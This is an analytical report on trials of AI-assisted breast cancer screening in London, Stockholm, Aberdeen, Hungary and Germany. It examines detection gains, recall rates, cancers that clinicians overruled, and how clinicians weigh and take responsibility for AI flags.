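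In the companion study, Kelly and colleagues projected that detection would rise by 17.7% at services that arbitrate all recalls and by 20.2% at those that arbitrate only disagreements. These projections did not allow for the effect of arbitration. The London figures before arbitration show almost the same rise, from 403 to 473 cancers, or 17%. After arbitration the rise was under 3%, and the data are consistent with no rise at all. The companion study's abstract gives the 17.7% without mentioning that arbitration comes afterwards, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily mistake it for the gain a screening programme would see.

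Google's own announcements have a similar problem. Matias and Shetty (2026), in *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*, lead with the finding that AI detected 25% of the interval cancers that screening had missed. Further down, they add that arbitrators "occasionally overruled" cancers that AI had detected. At the two London centres, AI flagged about 37 interval cancers, and the arbitrators overruled 28 of them, or about three quarters. Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, are more direct. They give the full number of overruled cancers and call for work on trust and on making AI's results easier to explain.

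### The 93 overruled cancers

The arbitrators overruled AI's recall for 93 women who had cancer. Of these cancers, 13 had been found at the original screen, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The arbitrators also overruled 2,307 of the 3,124 recalls that AI had proposed for women without cancer, so about 96% of their rejections were correct.

Accepting all these recalls would have been a poor trade-off, bringing in 2,307 women without cancer along with the 93 who had it, or about 25 healthy women for each cancer. Among the recalls that the arbitrators did allow in the version with AI, the ratio was about four to one. The overall recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to roughly 9%. To do better, arbitrators or a better AI system would have to pick out the few flagged women who have cancer.

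Specialists who had not taken part in the arbitration marked where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, for 84 of the 93 women. AI had boxed the wrong place in 36 of the 84. In 24 it had boxed only the cancer, and in 20 it had boxed the cancer and at least one other area. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and in each case AI had found one and missed another.

It is hard to fault the arbitrators over the 36 misplaced boxes. They looked where AI had placed the boxes and correctly saw no cancer there. A recall might still have helped, because tests at the clinic could have found the tumour elsewhere, but only by luck. Misplaced boxes also inflate the headline figures for AI. At the two London centres, AI alone flagged 27% of interval cancers and 29% of next-round cancers, but these figures fall to 16% and 15% if a flag counts only when a box is in the right place.

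The 24 cases with a single correct finding and no distractions are the best candidates for human error. Even in these cases, a box in the right place doesn't prove that anything was visible. For cancers that emerged later, the specialists worked back from the diagnosis and marked where the tumour would have been on the earlier mammogram, though the tissue may have looked normal at the time.

### Earlier images, extra boxes and trust

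Earlier mammograms were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated with AI. The arbitrators said these images had changed their decision for about two thirds of the women who had them. Warren and colleagues suggest that the arbitrators may have seen no change since the previous round and concluded that the area was harmless. That is usually sound reasoning, and AI had no access to the earlier images. However, the arbitrators said the same for 60% of all the AI cases with earlier images, so the overruled cancers differ little in this respect.

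In a survey after the study, 18 of the 21 arbitrators who responded said that the AI system was unreliable when earlier images existed, that it flagged too many calcifications, or both. Calcifications are specks of calcium that are usually harmless but can be an early sign of cancer. Research on other AI systems supports both complaints. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 Norwegian mammograms that two AI systems had scored among the most suspicious 5%, although the women had no cancer in the following six years. About 70% of the marked areas were calcifications alone. Two radiologists judged 56 of 60 cases clearly negative when they had earlier mammograms to compare, but only 35 of the other 60 without them. The radiologists knew that none of the women in either group had cancer, which probably made them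 readier to dismiss the marks in both.

Warren and colleagues suggest that extra boxes may also have distracted the arbitrators into overruling AI. AI drew an average of 1.27 misplaced boxes on the overruled cancers, compared with 0.52 across all cancers. This is weak evidence, because every box was misplaced in 36 of the overruled cancers. Those cases alone would be expected to raise the average, whether or not extra boxes distract anybody.

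The evidence on trust has a similar weakness. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with AI's assessment in 87% of the overruled cancers and in 48% of all cases arbitrated with AI, but they gave these ratings while deciding the case, and someone who has just rejected AI's recommendation will naturally be dissatisfied with it. In the survey, which is more informative, 15 of the 21 arbitrators "somewhat trusted" the AI system, the second-lowest of five options, and only five trusted it more. This seems reasonable for a system whose recalls were mostly wrong, as any reader's are in screening.

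### Did the arbitrators make mistakes, or was there too little to see?

The arbitrators recalled 93% of the cancers that the original screening had found and that the first clinician or AI had flagged. But when they reviewed AI's recalls, a cancer that would surface later made no apparent difference to their decision. They upheld about 24% of AI's recalls for women with an interval or next-round cancer, and 26% for women with no cancer.

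This suggests that the arbitrators lacked usable evidence in most of these cases. If general distrust of AI alone explained their decisions, they would have rejected too many of its flags but still favoured the women with visible signs of cancer. Some evidence suggests that flags from colleagues were more useful. When both readers at centre 2 were clinicians, the arbitrators recalled 14 of 29 flagged women with later cancers and about 30% of flagged women without cancer. The numbers are small, and clinicians tend to flag what other clinicians can see, so this doesn't show that the arbitrators treated AI unfairly.

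Two reviews from other countries help to show how often interval cancers are visible on the screening mammogram. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) examined 46 interval cancers in women in Norway who had been screened with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin slices. A different AI system had marked the right place in 16 of them. Three radiologists who knew where each tumour was thought that only ten of those 16 had shown an obvious sign or a subtle but significant one. In the other six, a correct mark would probably not have persuaded a radiologist to recall the woman.

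In a Swiss study, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists re-read the mammograms of 119 interval cancers, mixed with 90 normal ones, without knowing which was which. They would have ordered further tests for 37 of the cancers. Another AI system gave 11 of the remaining 82 a score of at least 50 out of 100. AI might help in these 11 cases, but Subelack and colleagues point out that researchers still need to study what radiologists should do when AI gives a high score to a mammogram that looks normal to them.

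A recall also does not guarantee a diagnosis. In their data, 16 of the 119 women had been recalled at the original screen, but further tests did not find the cancer. The London study counts a woman with cancer as detected if the arbitrators recalled her, so it would have counted women like these as detected. Some of the 93 women whose recall the arbitrators overruled would probably have left the assessment clinic without a diagnosis even if they had been recalled.

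The arbitrators' clearest mistakes were dismissing 13 cancers that both AI and the original screening had found, since the original clinicians had seen enough evidence to act. But AI may have had little to do with these errors. With two human readers, the arbitrators dismissed 26 cancers that the original screening had found. With AI as the second reader, they dismissed 24, and neither reader had flagged another three. Some of this loss seems to come from arbitration itself, or from arbitrating in a study.

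If this had been live screening, the two arbitrators would have made the final decision and had to explain it. A review of interval cancers would make their judgment look worse than it was, because it would include the women whose AI flag they had wrongly dismissed but none of the 2,307 whom they had rightly spared a recall. A woman who learned that AI had flagged her mammogram might assume that it had found her tumour, when the box it drew could have been somewhere else. A fair review would need a record of the boxes as well as the AI's yes or no.

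Warren and colleagues propose several ways to give arbitrators more information. The AI system could take earlier mammograms into account, show a confidence value for each box and name the type of abnormality it had marked. Clinicians could also receive feedback on which AI flags turned out to be cancer. A confidence value seems the most promising for cases in which clinicians see nothing, because it would give arbitrators a reason to act that does not depend on what they can see, provided that high scores are associated with later cancers. Extra imaging or an earlier follow-up would be another option for these women, but the study allowed only "recall" or "no recall".

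The most useful result for the simulations is an actual estimate of $r_m$, the chance that arbitrators recall a woman whose cancer only AI flagged. For later cancers it was at most about a quarter, because the first clinician had also raised some of the flags that the arbitrators upheld. The Victorian simulation assumed 97.5%, and in the Western Australian one AI improved detection only if $r_m$ was at least 63%.

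### What might differ in live screening

The arbitrators always knew which opinion was AI's, because AI's came as boxes on the images and the colleague's came on paper. They would also know this in routine screening, so knowing it makes the study more realistic. But it also means nobody can separate the effect of the label "AI" from the effect of what the boxes showed. To do that, researchers would have to show arbitrators the same marks, telling some that they came from a colleague and others that they came from AI.

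None of the decisions affected a patient. An arbitrator who knows that a woman they dismiss will not be screened again for three years may be more cautious than one working through old cases after hours. The first readers were working in ordinary double reading, with a human colleague as the second reader, and might flag more or fewer women if they knew that the only other reader was AI. Of the 22 arbitrators, 21 were new to AI. With months of practice and feedback, they might learn which of its flags to take seriously, or they might get used to dismissing them.

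The results could also depend on the equipment. Most of the mammograms came from Hologic machines, as did nearly 90% of the images used to train the AI system. Siemens machines supplied 0.9% of the training images but make up 16% of those in the English programme. On Siemens images, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI than with two clinicians. That estimate is based on only 35 cancers, so it is a reason to check other centres before relying on the London results there.

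Fiona Gilbert, a radiologist at the University of Cambridge and a co-author of both papers, told O'Hare of Imperial College London that the arbitration results would help determine how EDITH, the UK trial that follows, handles cases that AI flags but a clinician considers negative. Some evidence from real patients already exists from a live trial in Stockholm, where radiologists were also less willing to recall women whom only AI had flagged.

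## Stockholm: consensus discussions of cases flagged by AI

Stockholm's live trial, ScreenTrustCAD, ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital from April 2021 to June 2022. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) reported results for 55,581 women aged 40 to 74. The AI system was Insight MMG, made by the South Korean company Lunit, which reimbursed the hospital for its costs. The Stockholm radiologists were deciding whether to recall women who were waiting for a result, unlike the arbitrators in London.

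### Three readers for every woman

Two radiologists and the AI system read each woman's mammograms without seeing one another's opinions. If any of the three flagged her, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall her. These two were whichever of the hospital's 11 breast radiologists were available, and they may have already read the case. They could see the AI's overall score for the examination, an outline around each area it had marked and a score for each area, whereas the London arbitrators had only boxes around the marked areas.

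All three readers judged every case, so the researchers could work out afterwards what any combination of them would have achieved. For one radiologist plus AI, for example, they left out the women whom only the second radiologist had flagged. Unlike in the simulations, a panel had discussed every case that only the AI had flagged, and the women the panel recalled were then tested.

The weakness of this design is that each flagged case was discussed only once, by a panel that could see all three opinions. When AI alone had flagged a woman, the panel knew that two radiologists had cleared her. If AI had replaced one of them, the panel would have known of only one. The panel could also see AI's score when it discussed a radiologist's flag, so the trial's figures for "two radiologists" include disagreements settled with AI's help, and nobody measured ordinary double reading on these women.

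The researchers fixed the operating point before the trial, using 6,625 older examinations from two Stockholm hospitals with the same make of mammography machine. They chose the score, 53.4, at which one radiologist plus AI would have found 2% more cancers than two radiologists. The increase in the trial was larger, so here too a threshold set on old images performed somewhat differently on new ones.

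### More cancers and fewer recalls

The readers flagged 6,002 women between them. The panels recalled 1,716, of whom 269 had cancer. The table shows how many of these women would have been discussed, recalled and found to have cancer with each combination of readers.

| Readers | Consensus discussions | Recalls | Cancers found | Share of discussed women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | 40% |
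| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 31% |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 27% |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 29% |

With AI in place of the second radiologist, screening found 19 cancers that only AI had flagged and missed eight that only the second radiologist had flagged. The net gain of 11 cancers is a 4% increase, with an uncertainty range of 0% to 9%. The researchers were prepared to accept a loss of up to 15%, roughly the gap in sensitivity between the least and most sensitive quarters of radiologists.

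The same subtraction explains the fall in recalls. The panels recalled 87 of the 1,898 women flagged only by AI and 160 of the 1,030 flagged only by the second radiologist. Replacing the second radiologist with AI therefore led to 868 more discussions and 73 fewer recalls. If the panels had recalled both groups at the rate they recalled women flagged only by the second radiologist, total recalls would have risen by about 8% instead of falling by 4%. So the lower recall rate, one of the trial's main selling points, depends on the panels' reluctance to act on AI's flags.

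For every 100,000 women screened, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 consensus discussions. Even if each discussion took two radiologists ten times as long as a reading, the added discussions would use less than a third of the time saved.

Adding AI to two radiologists found the most cancers, 8% more than two radiologists alone, but it required 46% more discussions and saved no readings. AI reading alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, with 47% fewer recalls, but these figures come from discussions in which the panel also knew what two radiologists thought. Without those opinions, a panel might have recalled many more of the women AI flagged. Dembrower and colleagues also point out that if AI read alone, no physician would look at most of the mammograms, which raises questions about medical responsibility.

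### Recalls according to who raised the flag

A second analysis of the trial, published in *Radiology* in March 2025, grouped the discussions by who had flagged the woman. The percentages in the first two columns below come from *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The last column is their product.

| Flagged by | Recalled after discussion | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 discussions (approximate) |
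|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The AI-only row matches the 2023 paper exactly, with 87 recalls from 1,898 flags (4.6%) and 19 cancers from 87 recalls (22%). The other rows can't be reproduced this way because the later analysis left out 590 women, who accounted for 368 of the recalls. They may have been women who had reported a lump, since radiologists would recall many such women whatever the mammogram showed.

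Panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged by AI alone. Radiology Business described this gap as a difference in trust. Yet the women recalled after only AI flagged them were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those recalled after only one radiologist did. The researchers inferred that panels may be recalling too few of the women AI flags, and that the trial may therefore underestimate how much AI could help.

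### Do the radiologists trust AI too little?

They may, but these percentages don't show it, because the 22% covers only the 87 women whom the panels recalled, not the 1,811 whom they dismissed.

Suppose a panel recalls every woman it judges to have at least a 3% chance of cancer, no matter who flagged her. Of 1,000 women flagged only by AI, 46 look alarming to the panel, with an average chance of 22%, and the rest look harmless. Of 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist, 142 look slightly suspicious, with a chance of 3.4%, and the rest look harmless. This panel would produce the Stockholm percentages while applying the same standard to both groups. To show that panels undervalue AI's flags, researchers would need to know how many women just below the threshold for recall had cancer, which they can't work out from the cancer yield among women above it.

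The two groups also differ in that two radiologists had already cleared each woman flagged only by AI, while just one had cleared each woman flagged by a colleague. Dembrower and colleagues suggested in 2023 that this made the panels more likely to dismiss AI-only flags. If so, the panels may have been trusting their colleagues rather than distrusting AI, and they might have dismissed a radiologist's flag just as often if two other radiologists had cleared the woman.

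A fairer comparison is between cases flagged by two of the three readers, counting AI as one. The panels recalled 57.2% of women flagged by both radiologists but not AI, and 38.6% of those flagged by AI and only one radiologist, although cancer was ten times as common among the women recalled in the second group. This is better evidence that the panels gave AI too little weight, but mainly when it had cleared a woman. They recalled most of the women flagged only by the two radiologists, and about 39 in 40 of those recalled proved not to have cancer. These women were tested after recall, so no follow-up is needed to establish this.

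Across the whole trial, women whom AI had cleared made up half of all recalls (855 of 1,716) but had only 23 of the 269 cancers. A panel that gave AI's clearances more weight could have spared many healthy women a recall, but it would also have risked missing some of those 23 cancers. Some of the 855 women had probably reported a lump, which is a good reason to recall someone even when AI clears the image.

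Findings that only AI flags may also be harder for a radiologist to see, as the researchers acknowledge in passages quoted by AuntMinnie. AI marked the right place in all 19 cancers that it alone had flagged, and the same cannot be said of the cancers overruled in London. But a panel had found these 19 marks convincing enough to order tests, so they are likely to be the clearest ones.

One of the 19 was a 55-year-old woman with an AI score of 73, whose 9 mm invasive tumour had already spread to a lymph node. Another was a 49-year-old with a 6 mm invasive tumour and a score of 54, barely above the operating point. A panel that relied on the AI score to dismiss every case near the threshold would have missed the second tumour.

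The last column of the table shows that discussions of AI-only flags found cancer about twice as often as discussions of flags from one radiologist, even though the panels recalled women with AI-only flags at a third of the rate. AI-only flags therefore seem to deserve at least as much of a panel's time. Whether panels should recall more of these women depends on what happened to those they dismissed.

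### What follow-up would show

The panels dismissed 4,286 women. AI alone had flagged 1,811 of them, radiologists alone 1,985, and both AI and at least one radiologist 490. Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow the women for 23 months and count the interval cancers that a reader had flagged and a panel had dismissed.

If radiologists undervalue AI's flags, cancer should turn out to be more common among the 1,811 than among the 1,985. A rough benchmark for how many cancers would be a serious problem is the 2.7% cancer rate among women whom the panels recalled although AI had cleared them. If the same share of the 1,811, about 49 women, had a cancer that tests could have found at the time, recalling all 1,811 would have found cancer as often as those recalls did. If follow-up finds only a handful, the panels were right to dismiss nearly all the cases that only AI flagged.

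As in London, AI may have marked the wrong place in some cases, so a count of interval cancers would overstate the panels' mistakes. In the Norwegian review by Moshina and colleagues, AI had marked the wrong place in 11 of the 46 interval cancers. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) examined ten interval cancers in women to whom another AI system had given an intermediate or high score, and that system had marked the tumour in only three.

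A follow-up of 23 months could also be too short. Swedish women are due for screening every two years, so it would end just before the next round and leave out next-round cancers, which were more than half of the overruled cancers in London. The trial also cannot show which combination of readers leads to fewer interval cancers overall, because every woman went through the same three-reader process, and that comparison would take a trial with separate groups.

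In December 2024 Karin Dembrower, the radiologist who led the trial at the hospital, expected the interval cancer results by June 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024). The hospital adopted AI without waiting for these results, which do not seem to have been published as of early December 2026.

### Routine use since June 2023

In June 2023, Capio S:t Göran replaced one of the two radiologists who read each screening mammogram with Insight MMG, an AI system. Under the rule the hospital announced that spring, a radiologist and the AI read every mammogram independently. If either flags a woman, at least two radiologists discuss why and decide whether to recall her. The AI's output supports their discussion, but the AI makes no decisions. The hospital's report for 2025, *Kvalitetsredovisning Mammografimottagningen*, still describes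 reading by radiologists and AI, and records 54,700 screens that year.

The hospital's reported improvement after introducing AI is hard to rely on. According to AuntMinnie's conference report, flags rose from 7.4% of women before AI to 8.7% after, recalls fell from 2.8% to 2.5%, and detection rose from 4.8 to 5.5 cancers per 1,000. However, the same report gives 93 cancers in 16,217 women before AI and 154 in 26,629 after, which is 5.7 and 5.8 per 1,000, or almost no change. The periods were also five years apart, from July 2018 to March 2019 and from July 2023 to March 2024, according to Imaging Technology News (2024), so other things may have changed in between.

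Dembrower gave more recent figures in a talk in September 2025. Nicholls, in *One AI, one radiologist*, reports a 26% fall in the recall rate and a 12.2% rise in cancer detection, but does not say which periods these figures compare. The reduction in workload is easier to believe, because radiologists now do half as many initial readings. Dembrower said that reading time had fallen by 36% and that radiologists no longer had to work evenings and weekends to clear the backlog.

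When only the AI flags a case in routine use, one human reader has cleared it, instead of two as in the trial, so panels might have become readier to recall these women. The overall figures show no sign of this. Panels recalled about 29% of flagged women, compared with 31% for the same combination of readers in the trial. Separate figures for AI-only flags would be needed to tell whether panels had changed how they handle them.

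When asked who is responsible, Dembrower said the radiologist is "the lead and the decision maker". This is true of recall decisions, since no woman is recalled unless radiologists agree. If a panel dismisses a flag raised only by AI and the woman later develops cancer in the place AI marked, the panel made the decision not to recall her.

But panels see fewer than one woman in ten. The other 91% go back to routine screening because one radiologist and AI both cleared them, so no second clinician shares the responsibility. *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* (Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues, 2025) recorded the hospital staff's concerns before the change. Staff worried about the pressure on a radiologist who knows that nobody else will catch AI's mistakes, and about the radiologist overlooking symptoms that a woman mentions to the radiographer. Their solution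 to the second problem was for radiographers to mark these cases in the image system so that they went to a separate list.

Nearly everyone interviewed also asked who would be responsible for mistakes once AI had replaced a radiologist. The proposed remedies were to consult lawyers, clarify responsibilities and work towards national and European guidelines. Neither the single reader nor a woman whose cancer that reader and AI both missed could tell from these proposals whether the hospital or Lunit would share the blame.

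## Aberdeen: a further human review when only AI wants a recall

In Stockholm's routine screening, one radiologist and AI can together clear a woman. The GEMINI study in Aberdeen tested a more cautious rule on real patients, under which AI could add a human review but never remove one. NHS Grampian, the local health board, ran the study in its screening service from February to October 2023, and *Nature Cancer* published the results in March 2026 as *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The AI system was Mia, which Sharma and colleagues had used in their simulation. Its manufacturer, Kheiron, held the public grant that paid for the work and employed several of the co-authors, but university and health board staff did the analysis in a secure workspace that the company could not access.

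### How the rule works

Clinicians completed ordinary double reading, including any arbitration, without seeing AI's result. If they chose to recall a woman, the recall stood even if AI had not flagged her. If they decided against recall but AI had flagged her, the software released its result, with up to three areas outlined in yellow on each image. Two or three senior readers then reviewed the case and made the final decision. They could also see the woman's earlier mammograms, her clinical notes and any arbitration decision.

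According to the evaluation plan published with *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the extra review can add to the number of cancers found but cannot reduce it. That depends on keeping AI's result out of ordinary arbitration, because an arbitrator who can see that AI has cleared a woman may dismiss a colleague's correct flag. This was possible in Stockholm and may also be possible in a Leeds study that adds Mia's opinion to arbitrated cases as a third reading, according to its ISRCTN trial registration, *A prospective study to assess the impact and benefits*.

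The plan's claim also assumes that clinicians read just as carefully when they know AI will check their work. The Aberdeen results showed no sign that they read less carefully. Routine reading found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 8.0 in an earlier study at the same centre, and the recall rate was lower. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have read better because they were in a study, though longer gaps between screens after the pandemic could also explain the extra cancers. Seven months under observation can't show how clinicians would read after years of having AI check their work.

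Another advantage of the rule is that women still get ordinary double reading when the AI fails. Because of an old coding error, the system never sent Mia the mammograms of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible. If AI had replaced a reader, the service would have had to notice the fault and find a second clinician for each of them. Mia also excluded about a tenth of the examinations it did receive. The results cover 10,889 women.

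### From 1,345 flags to 11 cancers

AI flagged 1,345 women (12.4%) whom the clinicians had decided not to recall. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review raised detection by 10.4%, or one more cancer per 1,000 women, and raised recalls by 11.3%. Of the extra recalls, 20% led to a cancer diagnosis, close to the 21.9% for the centre's ordinary recalls.

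Both clinicians had cleared seven of the 11 women with cancer. Under the rule that Sharma and colleagues simulated, none of the seven would have been recalled, because two human clearances were final. For the other four women, one clinician had wanted a recall, though not necessarily because of the part of the breast where the cancer was found, and an arbitrator had decided against it. After AI flagged these four cases, senior readers reviewed them and reversed the arbitrator's decision. A service might find some such cancers without AI by having a second panel check arbitrators' decisions not to recall, but GEMINI didn't test that.

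Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive and four were ductal carcinoma in situ. Four of the 11 were high grade, three of them in situ and one invasive (grade 3, the most aggressive grade). The University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* describes most of the 11 as "invasive and high grade", although only one was both.

In their plan, the researchers had predicted about 38 extra recalls, with AI flagging around one woman in ten. AI flagged more than that, possibly because of a software update to the mammography machines. Kheiron had recommended recalibrating Mia before the study, but time and governance constraints prevented it, so the researchers used thresholds based on older images. At a stricter operating point, the senior readers would have reviewed 896 cases instead of 1,345, recalled 45 women and found 10 of the 11 cancers.

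A member of the study team timed the reviews with a stopwatch.

| Length of review | Cases | Recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

About 90% of the reviews took a minute or less, roughly as long as an ordinary reading. Even a short review comes on top of the usual readings, so these times don't support the researchers' conclusion that using AI this way "does not increase the overall reading time". If each review took the midpoint of its time band, the reviews lasted about 12 hours in total, or 24 to 35 hours of staff time for panels of two or three. This is a modest amount of time over seven months, but it falls on the most experienced readers.

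The senior readers dismissed 1,290 flags. In 53.6% of these cases, they saw no notable change since the previous mammogram, which Mia does not look at. In another 30.2% they judged the marked area benign, and in 7.0% AI had marked calcium in a blood vessel. Previous breast surgery explained 2.6% of dismissals, and earlier tests that had found no cancer explained 1.6%. The readers reported seeing no lesion in only 2.4%. In most cases they could see what AI had marked but did not think it warranted a recall. A version of Mia that compared current images with earlier ones might avoid many of these flags.

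### Saving readings elsewhere

The live rule adds work, so the researchers also simulated ways for AI to save some. Because two clinicians had read every case, the researchers could work out what would have happened if AI had taken the second clinician's place in some of them. They tried two rules:

- AI acts as second reader whenever it agrees with the first reader, whether on "recall" or "no recall".
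- AI acts as second reader only when it and the first reader both say "no recall".

In all other cases, a second clinician reads the mammograms as usual. If AI can confirm a recall, AI and the first reader can recall a woman whom a second clinician and an arbitrator would have cleared. The service did not recall these women during the study, so the simulation may have missed some cancers among them. If AI can only confirm a "no recall", the number of recalls can only fall, because some women no longer have a second reader who might have flagged them.

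The primary workflow, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main test, combines this "no recall" rule with the extra senior review, using two thresholds on the same AI score. A woman whose score is below the lower threshold needs no second clinician if the first reader has also cleared her. A woman whose score is above the higher threshold gets the senior review if the clinicians decide not to recall her. Women with scores in between have ordinary double reading.

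The table shows the change from ordinary double reading, assuming that one senior reader carries out each extra review.

| Arrangement | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review only (tested live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| AI as second reader whenever it agrees with the first | −0.9% | −5.8% | −44% |
| AI as second reader only when both say "no recall" | 0% | −12.2% | −37% |
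| Primary workflow | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

The small fall in recalls in the primary workflow is the net result of two larger changes. About 59 women without cancer would have avoided a recall because no second clinician read their mammograms, while the senior review would have recalled 55 others, including the 11 with cancer. Some versions with stricter thresholds reduced recalls by 3% to 6% and readings by 33% to 36%, while finding 8.5% to 9.4% more cancers. Every combination in which AI could also confirm a recall increased the recall rate.

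The 31% saving assumes a single senior reader, but GEMINI used two or three. Each extra person adds 1,345 readings, about 6% of the usual total, so the saving falls to 25% with two people and 19% with three. These savings are measured in readings, and because most of the reviews were short, the saving in time would fall by less. Nobody knows whether one senior reader would have recalled the same 11 women. The figures also leave out women whose images Mia cannot process. If those images still need two clinicians, the 31% saving falls to about 28%.

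The researchers call the primary workflow superior to double reading at detecting cancer. This result was almost certain once the senior readers had found several cancers, because their review can only add detections and the simulated triage happened to miss none of the 106 cancers found by routine reading. That result is still compatible with the triage missing nearly 3% of the cancers that routine reading finds.

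More importantly, the primary workflow drops the safeguard that AI can never remove a human review. A 37% reduction in readings implies that roughly three-quarters of the women would have had only one human reader. The first readers in GEMINI knew that a colleague would also read every case, so the simulation can't show how they would behave if AI's agreement were enough to clear a woman.

### The same idea in Hungary and Germany

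Ng and colleagues had already described a similar extra review at four sites of a Hungarian screening provider, using an earlier version of Mia. In the first pilot, a single radiologist reviewed 396 flagged cases and recalled six women, all of whom had cancer. An extended pilot covered more sites, and three radiologists read each flagged case before one of them made the final decision. In live use from July 2022, one of the three decided each case alone.

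The proportion of extra recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis fell from 100% in the first pilot to 59% in the extended pilot and 23% in live use. One possible reason is that women in the pilots had already received their double-reading results before the extra review, and the radiologists may have hesitated to withdraw an all-clear without strong evidence. In live use, women received their results only after the review.

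A German screening unit used its ordinary consensus meeting to review the cases AI flagged. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed 15,356 women there. Transpara, an AI system made by ScreenPoint Medical, scored each examination from 1 to 10. Every case with a score of 10 went to the meeting, along with those that either radiologist had flagged, and the two readers and a programme director decided whether to recall the woman. Adding AI increased the number of cases at the meeting from 1,403 to 2,264, recalls from 689 to 838 and cancers found from 105 to 115.

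Unlike Aberdeen's arbitrators, everyone at the German meeting could see AI's results, even for cases that only a radiologist had flagged. They could have dismissed a colleague's flag because AI gave the case a low score, and Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. AI's formal role was only to add cases for discussion, but it may also have prevented some recalls.

| | Aberdeen | Hungary, extended pilot | Hungary, live use | Germany |
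|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10,889 | 9,112 | 15,953 | 15,356 |
| Extra cases reviewed | 1,345 | 1,024 | 1,186 | 861 |
| Extra recalls | 55 | 22 | 48 | 149 |
| Extra cancers | 11 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Extra cancers per 1,000 reviews | 8 | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Increase in detection | 10.4% | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |

The panels differed much more in how many women they recalled than in how many cancers they found. The German meeting recalled 17% of the extra cases, compared with 4% in Aberdeen and 2% in Hungary's extended pilot, but all three found between 8 and 13 cancers per 1,000 extra reviews. Stockholm's panels found about 10 per 1,000 AI-only flags. The comparison is rough because the AI systems, thresholds and populations differed, but it suggests that when a panel recalls more women, most of the additional women may be healthy.

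The German results also give some support to keeping both clinicians. AI missed 13 of the 115 cancers, all of which the radiologists flagged. The 13 included four of the 12 triple-negative cancers, which are often aggressive and lack the receptors that several common breast cancer drugs target. The nine invasive cancers that only AI flagged were all of a less aggressive, hormone-sensitive type, so some may have been overdiagnosed. With AI in place of one radiologist, the unit would have found about 110 cancers, more than the two radiologists found but fewer than all three readers together. These numbers are too small to show that AI is worse than a radiologist at finding aggressive tumours.

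### The 1,290 recorded dismissals

Aberdeen's senior readers dismissed more than 23 AI flags for every woman they recalled. The software lists each case that AI flagged and the clinicians did not recall, and the clinical team then adds the result of its review. In GEMINI, about one woman in eight has a record showing that AI flagged her for recall and senior clinicians decided against it. When two clinicians miss a cancer in ordinary double reading, there may be no record that anyone suspected it.

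Some of these dismissals will probably prove wrong. Warren and colleagues found that arbitrators had overruled AI's flags for some interval and next-round cancers. The GEMINI study includes no interval cancers, because most of the women had been screened less than three years before the results appeared. The researchers plan to monitor these cancers through the centre's usual audit. The speed of the dismissals shows only that the senior readers were confident, though the GEMINI researchers take it as a sign that these readers could assess AI's opinion critically.

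The panel's instructions could make a later review uncomfortable. The researchers asked the senior readers to recall women with subtle changes as well as those with clearly suspicious findings. They based this on two categories that the NHS uses when reviewing earlier mammograms after an interval cancer: "unsatisfactory" and "satisfactory with learning points". If a reviewer puts a case the panel dismissed in either category, then under its own instructions the panel should have recalled the woman, even if an ordinary reader could have missed the signs without blame. The reviewer will also know that she had cancer, which the panel did not know.

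The record can also protect clinicians. A note that an area had not changed since the previous mammogram gives a reason that others can check. A review time of 20 seconds may look careless after a cancer diagnosis, but 841 of the 848 reviews that took 30 seconds or less ended in dismissal. If the senior readers worried more about blame, they could recall more women to be safe. At the German meeting's rate, they would have recalled about 230 women instead of 55, raising the service's overall recall rate from 5.0% to 6.6%.

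NHS Grampian's *GEMINI Participant Information Sheet* (2022) told women that it is "always a human who makes the final decision". That makes clinicians responsible if they dismiss a case AI flagged, but AI may get the credit when they recall a woman. Yvonne Cook, one of the women whose cancer the extra review found, told the University of Aberdeen that her tumour was "too small to be detected by the human eye", although senior readers had looked at the area AI marked and decided that she needed tests.

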